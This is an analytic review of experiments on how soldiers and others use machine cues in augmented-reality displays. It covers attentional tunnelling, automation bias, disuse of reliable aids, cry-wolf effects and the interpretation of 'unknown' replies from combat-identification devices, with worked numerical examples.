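Stopping and holding should depend on how much people rely on a cue, while capture should depend mainly on how conspicuous the cue is. In a second experiment from Illinois that bears on this difference, Yeh and Wickens asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets in simulated terrain, as if from an unmanned aircraft. Half of the participants steered through the terrain themselves. Some targets had cues, and the cues were right either 100% or 75% of the time. As before, the researchers added an unexpected, high-priority target without a cue. They reported the experiment in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000) and more fully in a 2001 article.

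Cues again helped people find the expected targets and drew attention away from the unexpected one. Both effects shrank when the cues were right only 75% of the time. Less reliable cues are just as bright, so the pull of a bright mark on attention cannot easily explain the change. People who trusted the cue less seem to have kept looking. But they also got less help from it, so making cues unreliable is a poor way to stop people missing unexpected targets.

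More realistic terrain made people rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable. Warden adds in her review of this research that later work by Yeh's group found more tunnelling with more immersive displays. Both findings come from the computer graphics of around 2000, and a see-through headset leaves the real scene in view rather than drawing a copy of it, so they may not hold for modern equipment. If they do, the headsets that show a scene most convincingly may also need the most care.

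### The effect in newer headsets

Warden's dissertation revisited the question with current equipment. She ran three experiments, each closer to real conditions than the last: a still scene on a wide desktop screen, a still scene in an augmented-reality headset, and a moving scene in virtual reality. In each, people looked for a routine target that was sometimes cued and a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. She compared single cues with pairs, such as an arrow showing the general direction and a highlight on the object itself.

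Cues improved the search in all three experiments. Pairs helped most in the headset, where many objects fell outside the small field of view. On tunnelling, Warden reports only "a trend" towards missing the uncued priority target, meaning a difference in the expected direction that is too weak or too uneven to count as established. The result fits Wickens's view, but it is much less striking than the drop from 72% to 53% in the Illinois experiment.

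A later experiment with a similar design let participants keep searching after they found the routine target. Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, analysed results from 35 people recruited at the University of Michigan. Each wore a HoloLens 2 headset, which shows symbols across 43 degrees, and searched a scene 157 degrees wide. Every scene held 18 objects, such as bottles, cans, rocks and logs. In 17% of trials, one object resembled a homemade bomb, which was more important than the routine target but never had a cue. Participants could select both the routine target and the bomb, and pressed another key when they had finished.

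Correct single cues cut the average search time by 4.1 seconds and the error rate by almost 19 percentage points. Averaged over correct and faulty cues, people took 6.0 seconds with a pair of cues and 6.8 seconds with a single cue, and made errors in 5.0% and 7.4% of trials, respectively. These results strengthen the case for cues, especially pairs. The published analysis does not include separate detection rates for the bomb, so it is unclear whether pairs made people more likely to miss it.

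The experiment by Warden and colleagues contains indirect evidence of narrowing. People made more errors in trials where the cue pointed to an empty spot while the routine target was elsewhere and unmarked. Warden and colleagues suggest that the cue may have narrowed attention around the place it marked. They also acknowledge that people may have given the cue too much weight when deciding, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

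### Unmarked lesions in X-rays

Radiologists have worked with machine cues for much longer than soldiers have. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a scan, and the radiologist decides what they are. Sometimes the software misses a tumour while marking a harmless spot or another tumour.

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022) cites studies of such marks in radiology and surgery, published between 1993 and 2020. They found that conspicuous marks can draw attention away from other important information, or lead people to stop searching too early, especially when the target is rare. Doctors have an older name for stopping too early, "satisfaction of search." Someone reading a scan who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another, even when no machine is involved.

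The comparison with radiologists matters because they search under easier conditions than riflemen. The scan is still, nobody is shooting at them, they have years of training in systematic search, and they can look again. If marks can still draw their attention away from an unmarked lesion, calm and expertise don't fully protect against the effect. But soldiers could be less vulnerable because many of the things they have to notice move, unlike a small tumour on a scan, and movement attracts attention even without a cue.

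### Forty soldiers at a checkpoint

The most direct evidence against the narrowing view comes from a U.S. Army laboratory. Gardony and colleagues put 40 active-duty soldiers in virtual-reality headsets and had them guard a checkpoint. The soldiers were all men and averaged about 22 years old. In each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the soldier from one of four places while civilians moved about nearby. The soldier had to use the figure's camouflage pattern to decide whether to let him pass as a friend or shoot him as an enemy. At the same time, the soldier had to report any civilian who appeared in one of four windows.

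The soldiers did this with yellow boxes around the figures, with a soft glow instead, and with no marks. In about half of the trials, the civilian appeared in the window only while the guard was looking at the approaching man. This timing was a good way to test for tunnelling because it tested what the guard noticed while the marked man had his attention.

Boxes made no notable difference. Across all conditions, the soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, taking 1.3 seconds on average. They were slightly less likely to report a civilian who appeared while they were looking at the approaching man (86% compared with 89%). That gap came mainly from the soft glow, which designers had proposed as a gentler alternative to the box.

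After exclusions, each condition in this experiment had roughly 680 trials with a civilian in a window, so a drop of 19 percentage points, like the one in the Illinois experiment, would have been obvious. The result counts against any claim that a box always makes soldiers miss what is happening to the side.

This result is much weaker evidence against the claim that Wickens and his colleagues actually make, because soldiers had reason to expect the civilian in the window. He appeared in about 80% of trials, while the nuclear device appeared in 10%. The soldiers knew that he could be in only four places, and they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the windows. He also kept moving after he appeared, which made him easy to see. Soldiers reported him 72% of the time even when they never looked directly at him. With detection so high, a modest loss of attention might not show up in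 the score. Gardony and colleagues raise most of these points, and add that the windows were all within 31 degrees of the centre of the view, while real threats can appear much further to the side.

The boxes were also a weak test of what a helpful cue does. Soldiers noticed the approaching man no sooner with a box than without one, probably because he too could start from only four places, so the boxes gave them no reason to search less. By design, the software also put false boxes on about a third of the civilians, or three to four of those in view at any time. Only about one box in four or five therefore marked the right man, and the researchers had told the soldiers to ignore the rest. In the second Illinois experiment, tunnelling had already shrunk when cues were right 75% of the time.

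Both sets of results can be right. Soldiers can watch for a second event despite a cue box if they expect it, know where it will happen and get plenty of practice. A sentry with a fixed list of windows to watch is close to this case. The Illinois participants knew to look for something rare but had little reason to expect it in any one trial, which is closer to what soldiers face in an ambush.

### How much a narrower search costs

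Cues can help a soldier overall despite tunnelling, because he may gain more on the marked targets than he loses on the unmarked ones. In the example of the 100 hidden men, the soldier finds 60 without cues. If cues reduce his success with unmarked men in the same proportion as in the Illinois experiment, from 72 to 53, he finds 44% of them instead of 60%. The table keeps the example's other assumptions.

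| Men the detector marks | Men found if he searches as carefully as before | Men found if his search narrows |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 92 | 89 |
| 60 | 84 | 78 |
| 30 | 72 | 61 |
| 20 | 68 | 55 |

With a good detector, narrowing takes away only part of the gain. The soldier does worse with the detector than without it only if it marks fewer than about 28 of the 100 men. That threshold is illustrative, and too uncertain for an army to use as a contract requirement, because the size of the loss from narrowing comes from one experiment with a flawed comparison.

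Counting men also treats every target as equally important. The people and objects that a detector leaves unmarked are not a random sample, because they include whatever its developers did not train it to find, such as a tripwire, an unfamiliar weapon or a child running into the street. The soldier must spot these with his own eyes, however well the detector finds riflemen. If his search narrows as much as it does in the table, he notices 44 out of 100 of them instead of 60.

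## The case that soldiers follow cues even when they are wrong

Tunnelling can make a soldier miss an unmarked target even when every cue is correct. A separate worry is that soldiers may follow cues that are wrong. A soldier who would have recognised a farmer without the display may fire at him because the display has put a box around him. People with this worry doubt that leaving the final decision to a person makes a cueing system safe, since the person may have stopped checking the cues by the time one is wrong.

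### False boxes and empty displays

Psychologists call it a commission error when someone acts on a false cue, and an omission error when someone fails to act because no cue appeared. In the village example, with the threshold at 0.50, the display puts a box around the farmer with the shovel but none around the man in the bush. A soldier who fires at the farmer makes a commission error, while one who walks past the bush because it has no box makes an omission error.

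Commission errors should be easier to prevent than omission errors. The box shows the soldier which object to check, and a second look may be enough to catch the mistake. To avoid omission errors, he has to search all the unmarked ground, which is the work he hoped the detector would spare him. He is also less likely to notice the detector's misses than its false alarms, because he can see that a box surrounds a goat but may never learn that he walked past a man. This may be why false alarms reduced people's trust more than misses did in earlier research that Warden and colleagues cite.

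An omission error can look like tunnelling because in both cases the soldier fails to notice someone the system has not marked. In tunnelling, he is focused on something on the display, whereas an omission error can happen while the display is blank, because he takes that to mean nobody is there.

A mistake of this kind usually kills a comrade only when other things have gone wrong too. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech study of twelve military police soldiers in live-fire scenarios, describes mistaken identification as the last link in a chain that can end in friendly fire. Other links include failures of navigation, communication and fire discipline. A false box is therefore most dangerous to a squad that is already lost or out of communication, and its soldiers are likely to have little attention left for checking it.

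### Why people stop checking

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave an influential account of both errors in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both come from how people divide their attention. Nobody can watch everything, so people give less attention to a job a machine seems to be doing well and more to the jobs that still need them. This usually does no harm, which encourages them to check even less, until the machine fails and they don't notice.

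In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people caught most of a machine's failures when watching it was their only task, but missed many when they had other work at the same time, which fits this account. Both experts and novices made these errors. A soldier on patrol always has other work, such as watching his footing, listening to the radio and keeping his place in the formation.

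Rare failures are the hardest to catch because checking so seldom finds one. Suppose a careful look at a cued object takes two seconds. A soldier who checks every cue spends 12 seconds per false cue if one in six is wrong, over three minutes if one in a hundred is wrong, and more than half an hour if one in a thousand is wrong. A soldier with other tasks will probably stop checking long before then.

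A soldier who has never seen his detector fail has also had no practice at recognizing a failure, so the first one may do more harm than later ones. *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention* (Wickens and Xu, 2002), a review of experiments on imperfect automation, considered the harm from first and later failures separately to allow this kind of comparison. The risk from a first failure is also part of the reason instructors make the machine fail on purpose in some training.

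If people check reliable machines less, each failure should do more damage. Researchers call this the lumberjack principle, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The evidence for it is mixed. Wickens and Xu found only a fairly weak link between how reliable automation was and how much performance suffered when it failed. Even if the principle holds, a better detector can leave soldiers making fewer errors. If a detector gives 20 wrong cues in 100 and a soldier follows 60% of the wrong ones, he acts on 12 wrong cues. If a better detector gives one wrong cue in 100 and he follows every cue, he acts on one.

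Parasuraman and Manzey also explain why some participants in the research they reviewed followed the machine even while looking at information that contradicted it. Looking at an object takes less attention than comparing it with what one is searching for, and the comparison reveals the mistake.

### An arrow that points to the wrong object

In a 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues tested this with a see-through headset, the HoloLens 2. They analysed results from 56 psychology students at Colorado State University, who searched a room containing 48 objects made of coloured toy blocks. Before each search, the headset showed a picture of the target for five seconds. The student then looked for it unaided or with one of the cues from the laboratory's earlier experiment: the arrow, the minimap or the icon, which was a picture of the target that stayed in view.

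The cues were always right for half of the students. For the other 28, they were wrong on two of the twelve trials with each cue (17%). On those trials the target was not in the room, and the arrow and the minimap pointed to a lookalike that differed from the target in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

Warden and colleagues told these students that the cues "may NOT BE PERFECTLY RELIABLE" but gave no figure for the cues' reliability. They also did not tell the students after each trial whether their responses had been right.

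| Cue | Correct answers when the cue was right | Correct answers when the cue was wrong | Average time when students rejected a wrong cue | Average time when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 41.0 s | 11.3 s |
| Icon | 80% | 43% | 52.1 s | 37.6 s |

Students' accuracy was nearly the same with a wrong minimap as with a wrong arrow. Cues that showed students where to look therefore helped them most when correct, but also misled them most when wrong.

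Warden and colleagues give two conflicting figures for how often students correctly answered "not present" when the icon was wrong, 43% and 57%. The 57% is almost certainly the error rate, because they also report 23% accuracy on wrong-cue trials across all three cues, which is the average of the accuracies for each cue (13%, 13% and 43%).

These percentages are based on few trials. Each of the 28 students had two trials with a wrong cue of each type, so the arrow was wrong in 56 trials, and students answered about seven of those correctly. The gap between the arrow and the icon is too large to be due to chance, but the 41-second average for rejecting a wrong arrow comes from only those seven or so trials.

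Students selected an object by looking straight at it and pressing a button, so everyone who chose the lookalike had looked at it directly. This fits the idea that people can look at the evidence without using it, but it could also be simply that they had forgotten some details of the target. With the arrow or the minimap, they had to compare the object with a picture they had last seen at least ten seconds earlier.

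The icon trials help to separate these explanations because the icon, unlike the arrow, did not point students to the lookalike. Even on the trials that count as errors, the icon showed an accurate picture of the target and was misleading only in that the room held nothing to match it. Students could compare the picture directly with the lookalike, yet they still answered wrongly 57% of the time. The lookalikes were therefore hard to reject even without an arrow, so blind trust in the arrow cannot fully explain the 87% error rate with it. The 30-point difference between the two rates is a better guide to the harm the arrow did, although it includes the effect of having to rely on memory.

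Warden and colleagues also allow for ordinary mistakes. Students made errors on roughly 30% of unaided trials, about half the error rate with a wrong icon, so the researchers attribute about half of the icon errors to ordinary mistakes and the rest to automation bias. They also attribute most errors with the arrow and minimap to automation bias. The unaided trials are a poor comparison, however, because the target was usually in the room, and a student searching for an absent target has to reject every object, including the lookalike.

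This also explains why it took so long to overrule the arrow. In her dissertation, Warden gives the formula for a search in which the target is absent:

a + nT

A searcher who has to rule out every object cannot stop halfway, so the search time is the number of objects multiplied by the time to reject one. Warden and colleagues put that time at about 0.4 seconds in the 2023 experiment, so ruling out all 48 objects should take about 19 seconds. Students who rejected a wrong arrow took 30 seconds longer than those who accepted it, so they seem to have searched the whole room and looked more carefully than usual. A soldier has an easier task if he only needs to decide that the man in the cue's box is a farmer, without proving that there is no gunman anywhere else.

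The warning seems to have had little effect. On average, students with imperfect cues answered as fast as those with perfect ones. They slowed down somewhat when a cue was wrong, even with the arrow, which suggests that some had doubts. But they could learn how often the cues failed only by catching the failures themselves. Each student saw six wrong cues in 36 cued trials and, at the average detection rate of 23%, would have caught one or two. A system that was wrong 17% of the time would therefore have seemed to them to be wrong about 4% of the time. This is an inference, because Warden and colleagues did not ask the students how reliable they thought the cues were.

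Soldiers have the same problem whenever nobody goes back to check. Suppose the detector draws a box around a "gunman" at a window, and the patrol avoids the window and moves on. The patrol never learns that the gunman was a curtain, so the mistake doesn't reduce its trust in the detector.

The students had no military training, and the researchers chose the errors in advance. The lookalikes imitate one kind of mistake that image-recognition software could make. In the village, this would be a box on the scarecrow, which could also deceive a tired soldier. A box on the goat would be much easier to dismiss. How often soldiers follow false cues will therefore depend on whether their detector tends to confuse the same things people do. The experiment used the harder case, but it is realistic. Experts had told Warden and colleagues that a major concern for forward observers, the soldiers who direct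 artillery fire, is mistaking an irrelevant object on the ground for the one they are looking for.

### Hand-held and head-mounted cues

An earlier experiment, described by Warden and colleagues, also suggests that soldiers follow cues even when they are wrong. Soldiers searched for enemy targets with cues that were right 85% of the time. The cues appeared either as a possible location on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a head-mounted display. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target.

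This experiment was probably the one in *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), which compared helmet-mounted with hand-held displays. The paper's abstract does not mention a reliability of 85%, so the match is unconfirmed. Warden and colleagues cite Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), but the description fits that paper less well. It reports the unmanned-aircraft experiment, in which cues were right either 100% or 75% of the time.

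The comparison matters for armies that plan to move information from a soldier's tablet to his glasses. A soldier with a tablet has to look down, read the position, look up and find that place in the scene. This is slow, but it makes him examine the scene before he settles on an object. An arrow in his glasses removes that work, so he has one less chance to notice that something is wrong.

Head-mounted cues can also work poorly for reasons unrelated to trust. In 2003 experiments by Yeh and colleagues, people detected cued targets better with a helmet display than with a hand-held one when the helmet display showed little else. When the researchers added information irrelevant to the task, the clutter made people worse at detecting targets than they were with the hand-held display. A poor result with a cluttered headset is therefore not enough to show that soldiers trusted it too much.

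### A robot's advice about whether to kill

In the headset experiments, people saw the cue before they decided. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a machine disagrees with an answer people have already given.

In the first of the two experiments, 135 participants took part in a simulated drone mission with twelve rounds. In each round, eight grey images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could process images but could make mistakes, and that the decision was theirs. Its opinions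 were actually random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time. They went against their first judgement on whether to fire in 61.9% of these cases. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance, when the robot disagreed.

If participants' first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, these figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when it did. They kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, so they were not simply obeying the robot, but they gave up so many correct answers that its advice still made them much less accurate.

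Participants' confidence ratings support the same conclusion. Those who switched to the robot's answer had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100 on average, while those who kept their own had rated theirs at 66. Those who switched were no more confident afterward, rating their new answer at about 48. They seem to have adopted the robot's answer without being convinced by it.

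Participants who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to give way to it. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted its competence and were not just deferring to an authority. But participants rated its intelligence after the task, so some may have rated it highly because they had already followed it. Those who met the robot in person gave way about as often as those who saw it on a screen.

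The robot's advice was random, so participants relied on it more than its accuracy warranted. It is harder to say that they were careless. They never learned whether an answer was right, and twelve rounds gave them almost no chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, or about six. A robot as accurate as they were (72%) that made its mistakes independently would have disagreed in about 40%, or roughly five. A participant who assumed that a robot built to process images would do better than 72% had good reason to switch when in doubt, but the assumption was mistaken and nobody had given them evidence for it.

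The task was also very different from searching for targets on foot. It tested memory for symbols that had already vanished, whereas a soldier can often keep watching the man in the box. The advice came from a talking robot with facial expressions and gestures, which Holbrook and colleagues had designed to seem as human as possible. Participants could take as long as they liked and were in no danger. Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not intend the task to model how the military identifies targets. They wanted participants to feel that the stakes were serious, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

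The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often soldiers would follow a false box, but better evidence against the assumption that people will stick to their own judgement because lives depend on it. Participants were more reluctant to reverse a decision that a target was civilian than one that it was an enemy, so the stakes did affect them. They still reversed most of their decisions about whether to fire when the robot disagreed.

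### When following a cue is reasonable

A soldier who follows a wrong cue has made an error, but following it may still have been his best choice if the cue is usually right and he had only half a second to decide. Counting the wrong cues that soldiers followed therefore can't show by itself that they trust cues too much.

The Colorado experiment shows how misleading such a count can be. Students with the imperfect arrow answered correctly on 89% of the trials when it was right and 13% when it was wrong, or about 76% overall. Without a cue, they scored 65%. But the arrow was right on ten trials out of twelve, so a student who always followed it would have scored 83%. By this measure, the students would have done better to trust the arrow more. Some of their errors with correct arrows were probably slips, since even students with perfect arrows scored only 92%. Still, their overall scores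 are not evidence that they relied on the arrow too much.

That conclusion holds only if every error is equally bad, and shooting a farmer is worse than taking too long to find a toy block. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If a soldier could have looked again and seen that the farmer had a shovel, he has not met this duty just because his sight is right five times in six.

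Whether a second look is worth the risk depends on how often the cue is wrong, how much the look reveals and how dangerous the delay is. Suppose a soldier sees 100 boxes, each around either a gunman or a farmer. Looking for one more second lets him recognise nine farmers in ten, but each gunman has a 2% chance of shooting him in that second. If 20 of the boxes are wrong, checking spares 18 farmers, and he can expect to be hit 1.6 times. If only one box is wrong, checking spares 0.9 farmers on average, and he can expect to be hit about twice. Few people would excuse a soldier for not checking in the first case, but people who agree on all the numbers could still disagree about what he should do in the second. The example doesn't settle how reliable a cue must be before it is worth showing.

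To tell over-trust from sensible reliance, researchers need to know what the same soldiers would have done without the cue. If soldiers correctly hold fire on an unmarked farmer 95 times in 100 but on a boxed one only 60 times, the box has led them into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. If they can't recognise him either way, the problem is the light or the sensor. The students' choices would be easier to interpret if Warden and colleagues had reported how often students without the cue mistook the same lookalikes for an absent target.

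An experiment also has to vary the time available, because a soldier who had no time to check a cue cannot be blamed for not checking it. Warden and colleagues set their students no deadline, which suggests that those who chose the lookalike after 11 seconds could have looked for longer. But they also asked the students to be as fast and as accurate as possible, without saying how much speed to give up for accuracy, so a student who favored speed was still following the instructions.

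Another test is whether people rely less on a cue when it becomes less accurate. The military personnel in Yeh and Wickens's unmanned-aircraft experiment did so to some extent. The students in Colorado did not appear to, since they took as long with imperfect cues as with perfect ones. But they had little evidence of how accurate the cues were, because they had no feedback and had probably caught only one or two errors.

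The best evidence of over-trust comes from cases in which people rely on a cue more even though it is no more accurate. For example, among the soldiers with 85% reliable cues, a wrong cue did more harm on a head-mounted display than on a hand-held one. Part of that difference could still be sensible, because soldiers have good reason to search more for themselves if a hand-held display is awkward to use.

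This explanation works less well for the three experiments in Warden's dissertation. People followed incorrect cues in these too, and did so slightly more with a pair of cues than with a single one. They had no good reason to believe the pair more, because an arrow and a highlight that come from the same detection give no more evidence of a target than the highlight alone.

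## The case that soldiers ignore cues they should use

Warnings against over-trust can also lead to deaths if they make soldiers ignore a detector that finds men they would miss. The soldier in the earlier example finds 60 of 100 hidden men alone and 84 with a detector's help. If he ignores half of the boxes on men he would otherwise have missed, he finds 72. If he ignores all of them, he finds only 60. People who worry about disuse think this could easily happen, because seeing a machine make mistakes can make people reluctant to use it, even when it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

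The harm from ignoring a cue is also hard to see afterwards. A soldier who shoots a farmer because the display wrongly marked the farmer as a target has good reason to tell investigators about the error. But when a squad walks into an ambush that its display had marked, investigators learn about the ignored cue only if a survivor remembers it or the system recorded it.

### Searching photographs of Fort Sill

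Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues, who tested students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes two versions of the task. In both, students saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained one camouflaged soldier. The students judged whether a soldier was there, and so did a "contrast detector" that supposedly scanned each photograph for signs of a human being.

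In the first version, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students erred 27% of the time when it was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), which reports a sample of 91 students, found that misuse (over-relying on the detector) was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

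The two rates also give a rough idea of how often the students would have made errors without the detector. Someone who ignored the detector would make errors equally often whether it was right or wrong. If the detector's answers only ever made students more likely to agree with it, their unaided error rate must have been between 13% and 27%.

A good detector is right far more often than it is wrong, so students in this experiment had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The experiment therefore supports the people who fear over-trust less than it first appears to. The table applies the two average rates to 100 photographs at each level of reliability. It is approximate, because the researchers used a signal-detection measure of error rather than a simple count, and the rates may have differed between groups.

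| Detector's accuracy | Errors when it was wrong | Errors when it was right | Total errors | Errors if students had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 60% | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 40 |

With the best detector, about four in five errors came after correct advice, and students would have done better to follow the detector every time. With the other two detectors, they did better by also using their own judgement than they would have by always following the advice. So a wrong answer from the detector was more likely to lead to an error than a right one, but ignoring correct advice could account for most of the errors when the detector was good.

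In the second version, students gave their answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's. At the end, the researchers told some students how many errors the student and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a related experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, the detector had made half as many errors as the students, and 67% still chose to ignore it.

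Relying on their own decisions cost the students little. A student who had been wrong on 40 of 200 photographs, with a detector wrong on 20, could expect $4.00 from his own decisions and $4.50 from the detector's. Some may have been willing to give up 50 cents to rely on themselves. They also had to accept all of the detector's decisions or none, while a soldier can follow one cue and ignore the next.

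Dzindolet and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions by order. In their account, people who see a machine's answer first use it as a shortcut, while people who have already decided prefer their own answer. Order may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people in Holbrook's drone experiment who had already committed to an answer still switched to the robot's 58% of the time when it disagreed. The two versions also measured different things, individual answers in one and a single choice about payment in the other.

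If it does matter, the risk depends on the equipment. Goggles that draw a box around a figure before the soldier notices it resemble the first version. An aid that a rifleman consults after spotting someone is closer to the second, so the rifleman may be more inclined to overrule it.

### When overruling a good aid makes sense

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley studied people who used aids that were right 93% of the time. They compared the participants' results with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions, because people often get less from an aid than an ideal user would.

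The ideal user defers more than one might expect. Suppose someone who is right 80% of the time alone gets yes-or-no advice from an aid that is right 93% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and equally common, a standard signal-detection calculation gives a best possible accuracy of about 94%. To reach it, he should overrule the aid only when what he sees very clearly contradicts it, which happens about once in 40 decisions. About a third of those overrulings will still be wrong.

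A soldier who prides himself on independence may therefore lose most of the benefit of a very accurate aid. The calculation changes if he can look longer, which improves his own accuracy, or if shooting the wrong person is worse than missing an enemy.

### Mistakes people expect from humans but not from machines

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students to compare reliance on machines with reliance on other people. The students had a bias towards relying on themselves. When asked, they favoured automated aids over human ones, but in the task they were more likely to underuse the automated aid than the human one.

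The researchers explained this by proposing that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever make mistakes. If a machine misses a camouflaged man, which would be an ordinary mistake for a human helper, it violates the expectation that made people trust it, and they may conclude that it doesn't work at all. The same expectation can therefore cause both high initial trust and later disuse.

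The schema also suggests that some harmless errors do lasting damage to soldiers' trust. A box around the goat in the village is unlikely to get anyone shot, but it may reduce trust in the detector more than a box around the scarecrow would, because the mistake is so obvious.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies with the Fort Sill photographs, on how trust changed. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more.

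Dzindolet and colleagues found that the explanation increased reliance even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it, which limits its value as a remedy for disuse. Ideally, a soldier who learns that his detector mistakes sun-warmed rocks for people would check its cues carefully among rocks in the evening and trust them more elsewhere. The students' general rise in trust suggests that some soldiers would instead trust the detector more everywhere, so the explanation could keep them using a bad detector as well as a good one.

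### After a morning of false alarms

Researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect when people ignore an alarm because it has been false before. Unlike the reaction to a single surprising error, this can be partly sensible, because if most of the boxes a soldier saw this morning were around gateposts, the next one probably is too.

A soldier who simply responds less often will ignore true cues along with false ones. As a rough model, suppose he doesn't examine each cue, but acts on a share of them equal to the share that were right in the past. If 60 of 100 cues are right, he acts on 36 of the 60 true cues and 24 of the 40 false ones. His caution makes him ignore 24 real targets, and he still reacts to 24 things that aren't targets.

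The same model shows how disuse can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive detector. In the village example, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the number of enemies with boxes from two to four, but only half of the boxes were then right. A soldier who acts on every box at the high threshold responds to two enemies. If he acts on half of the boxes at the low threshold, he still responds to two enemies on average, and also to two false alarms. At the middle threshold he responds to 1.8 enemies. He would do better to glance at every box and use his distrust to decide how long to look.

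An experiment by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton suggests that people may not track how often an alarm is right. Participants seemed to attend only to how often the automation raised an alarm, not to how it otherwise behaved. But the researchers used a model to trace this to the task's simple rewards, which included no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. Soldiers who had to walk 200 metres to check a false alarm would soon notice the wasted effort.

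In a 1995 study cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, people were less prone to the cry-wolf effect when they were told how trustworthy an alarm was. Without that information, the habit of ignoring cues can be hard to undo, because a soldier who no longer looks where the boxes appear doesn't learn when they are right.

There is also evidence that people do not abandon a machine as soon as it fails. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people operate a simulated orange-juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems manually or automatically. Some people preferred manual control and others automation, and they rarely switched during a session, even after a failure. How a soldier uses his detector in its first week may therefore matter more than how he reacts to any one of its mistakes.

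### What an "unknown" reply means

Aids that identify friendly soldiers present a different problem, because their two possible results deserve different amounts of trust. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, describes the kind that Canadian researchers studied. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal to the person in the soldier's sights. If that person has a working transponder on his helmet, it decodes the signal and replies, and the soldier learns that the person is a friend. If there is no reply, the person is "unknown".

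A "friend" reply is strong evidence that the target is a friend, since an enemy could produce it only with a captured transponder or by standing close to someone who wears one. An "unknown" result could mean an enemy, a civilian, an ally with different equipment or a comrade with a flat battery. The chance that it means an enemy depends on who is in the area. Suppose one transponder in ten fails. In an assault on a trench with 50 friends, 50 enemies and no civilians, the aid would return "unknown" for 55 people, 50 of them (91%) enemies. In a village with 20 friends, 10 enemies and 70 civilians, it would return "unknown" for 82 people, only 10 of them (12%) enemies.

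The device works equally well in both places, but a soldier who fires on "unknown" in the village is misusing it, and one in the trench who ignores the reply loses useful information. A soldier who has learned from bad experience with "unknown" to distrust the whole device may also ignore "friend", the reply that could stop him killing a comrade.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested reliance on such an aid in a study published in 2009, which Bryant summarises. They measured reliance by what people did. From how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends, the researchers calculated each participant's decision criterion, then compared it with the best possible one. If both errors are equally costly, the ideal value after an "unknown" reply is

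β = P(friend | unknown) / P(enemy | unknown)

Here β is the soldier's threshold for firing. He fires when his own evidence is at least β times as likely if the person is an enemy as if the person is a friend. If 80% of "unknown" people are enemies, β should be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so he should fire even when his own evidence leans somewhat towards "friend". If "unknown" people are evenly split, β should be 1 and the reply should not influence his decision. A participant whose β stays near 1 when it should be 0.25 is relying on the aid too little, and one whose β falls to 0.1 is relying on it too much.

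Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate, according to Bryant. That means they adjusted how readily they fired to how reliable the aid's reply was, rather than obeying it. Encouragingly, this suggests that people disuse an aid partly because they don't know how reliable it is, which is easier to correct than stubbornness. But the researchers could state an exact figure because they had programmed the errors. In the field, the reliability of an "unknown" reply would change whenever the squad moved from the trench to the village.

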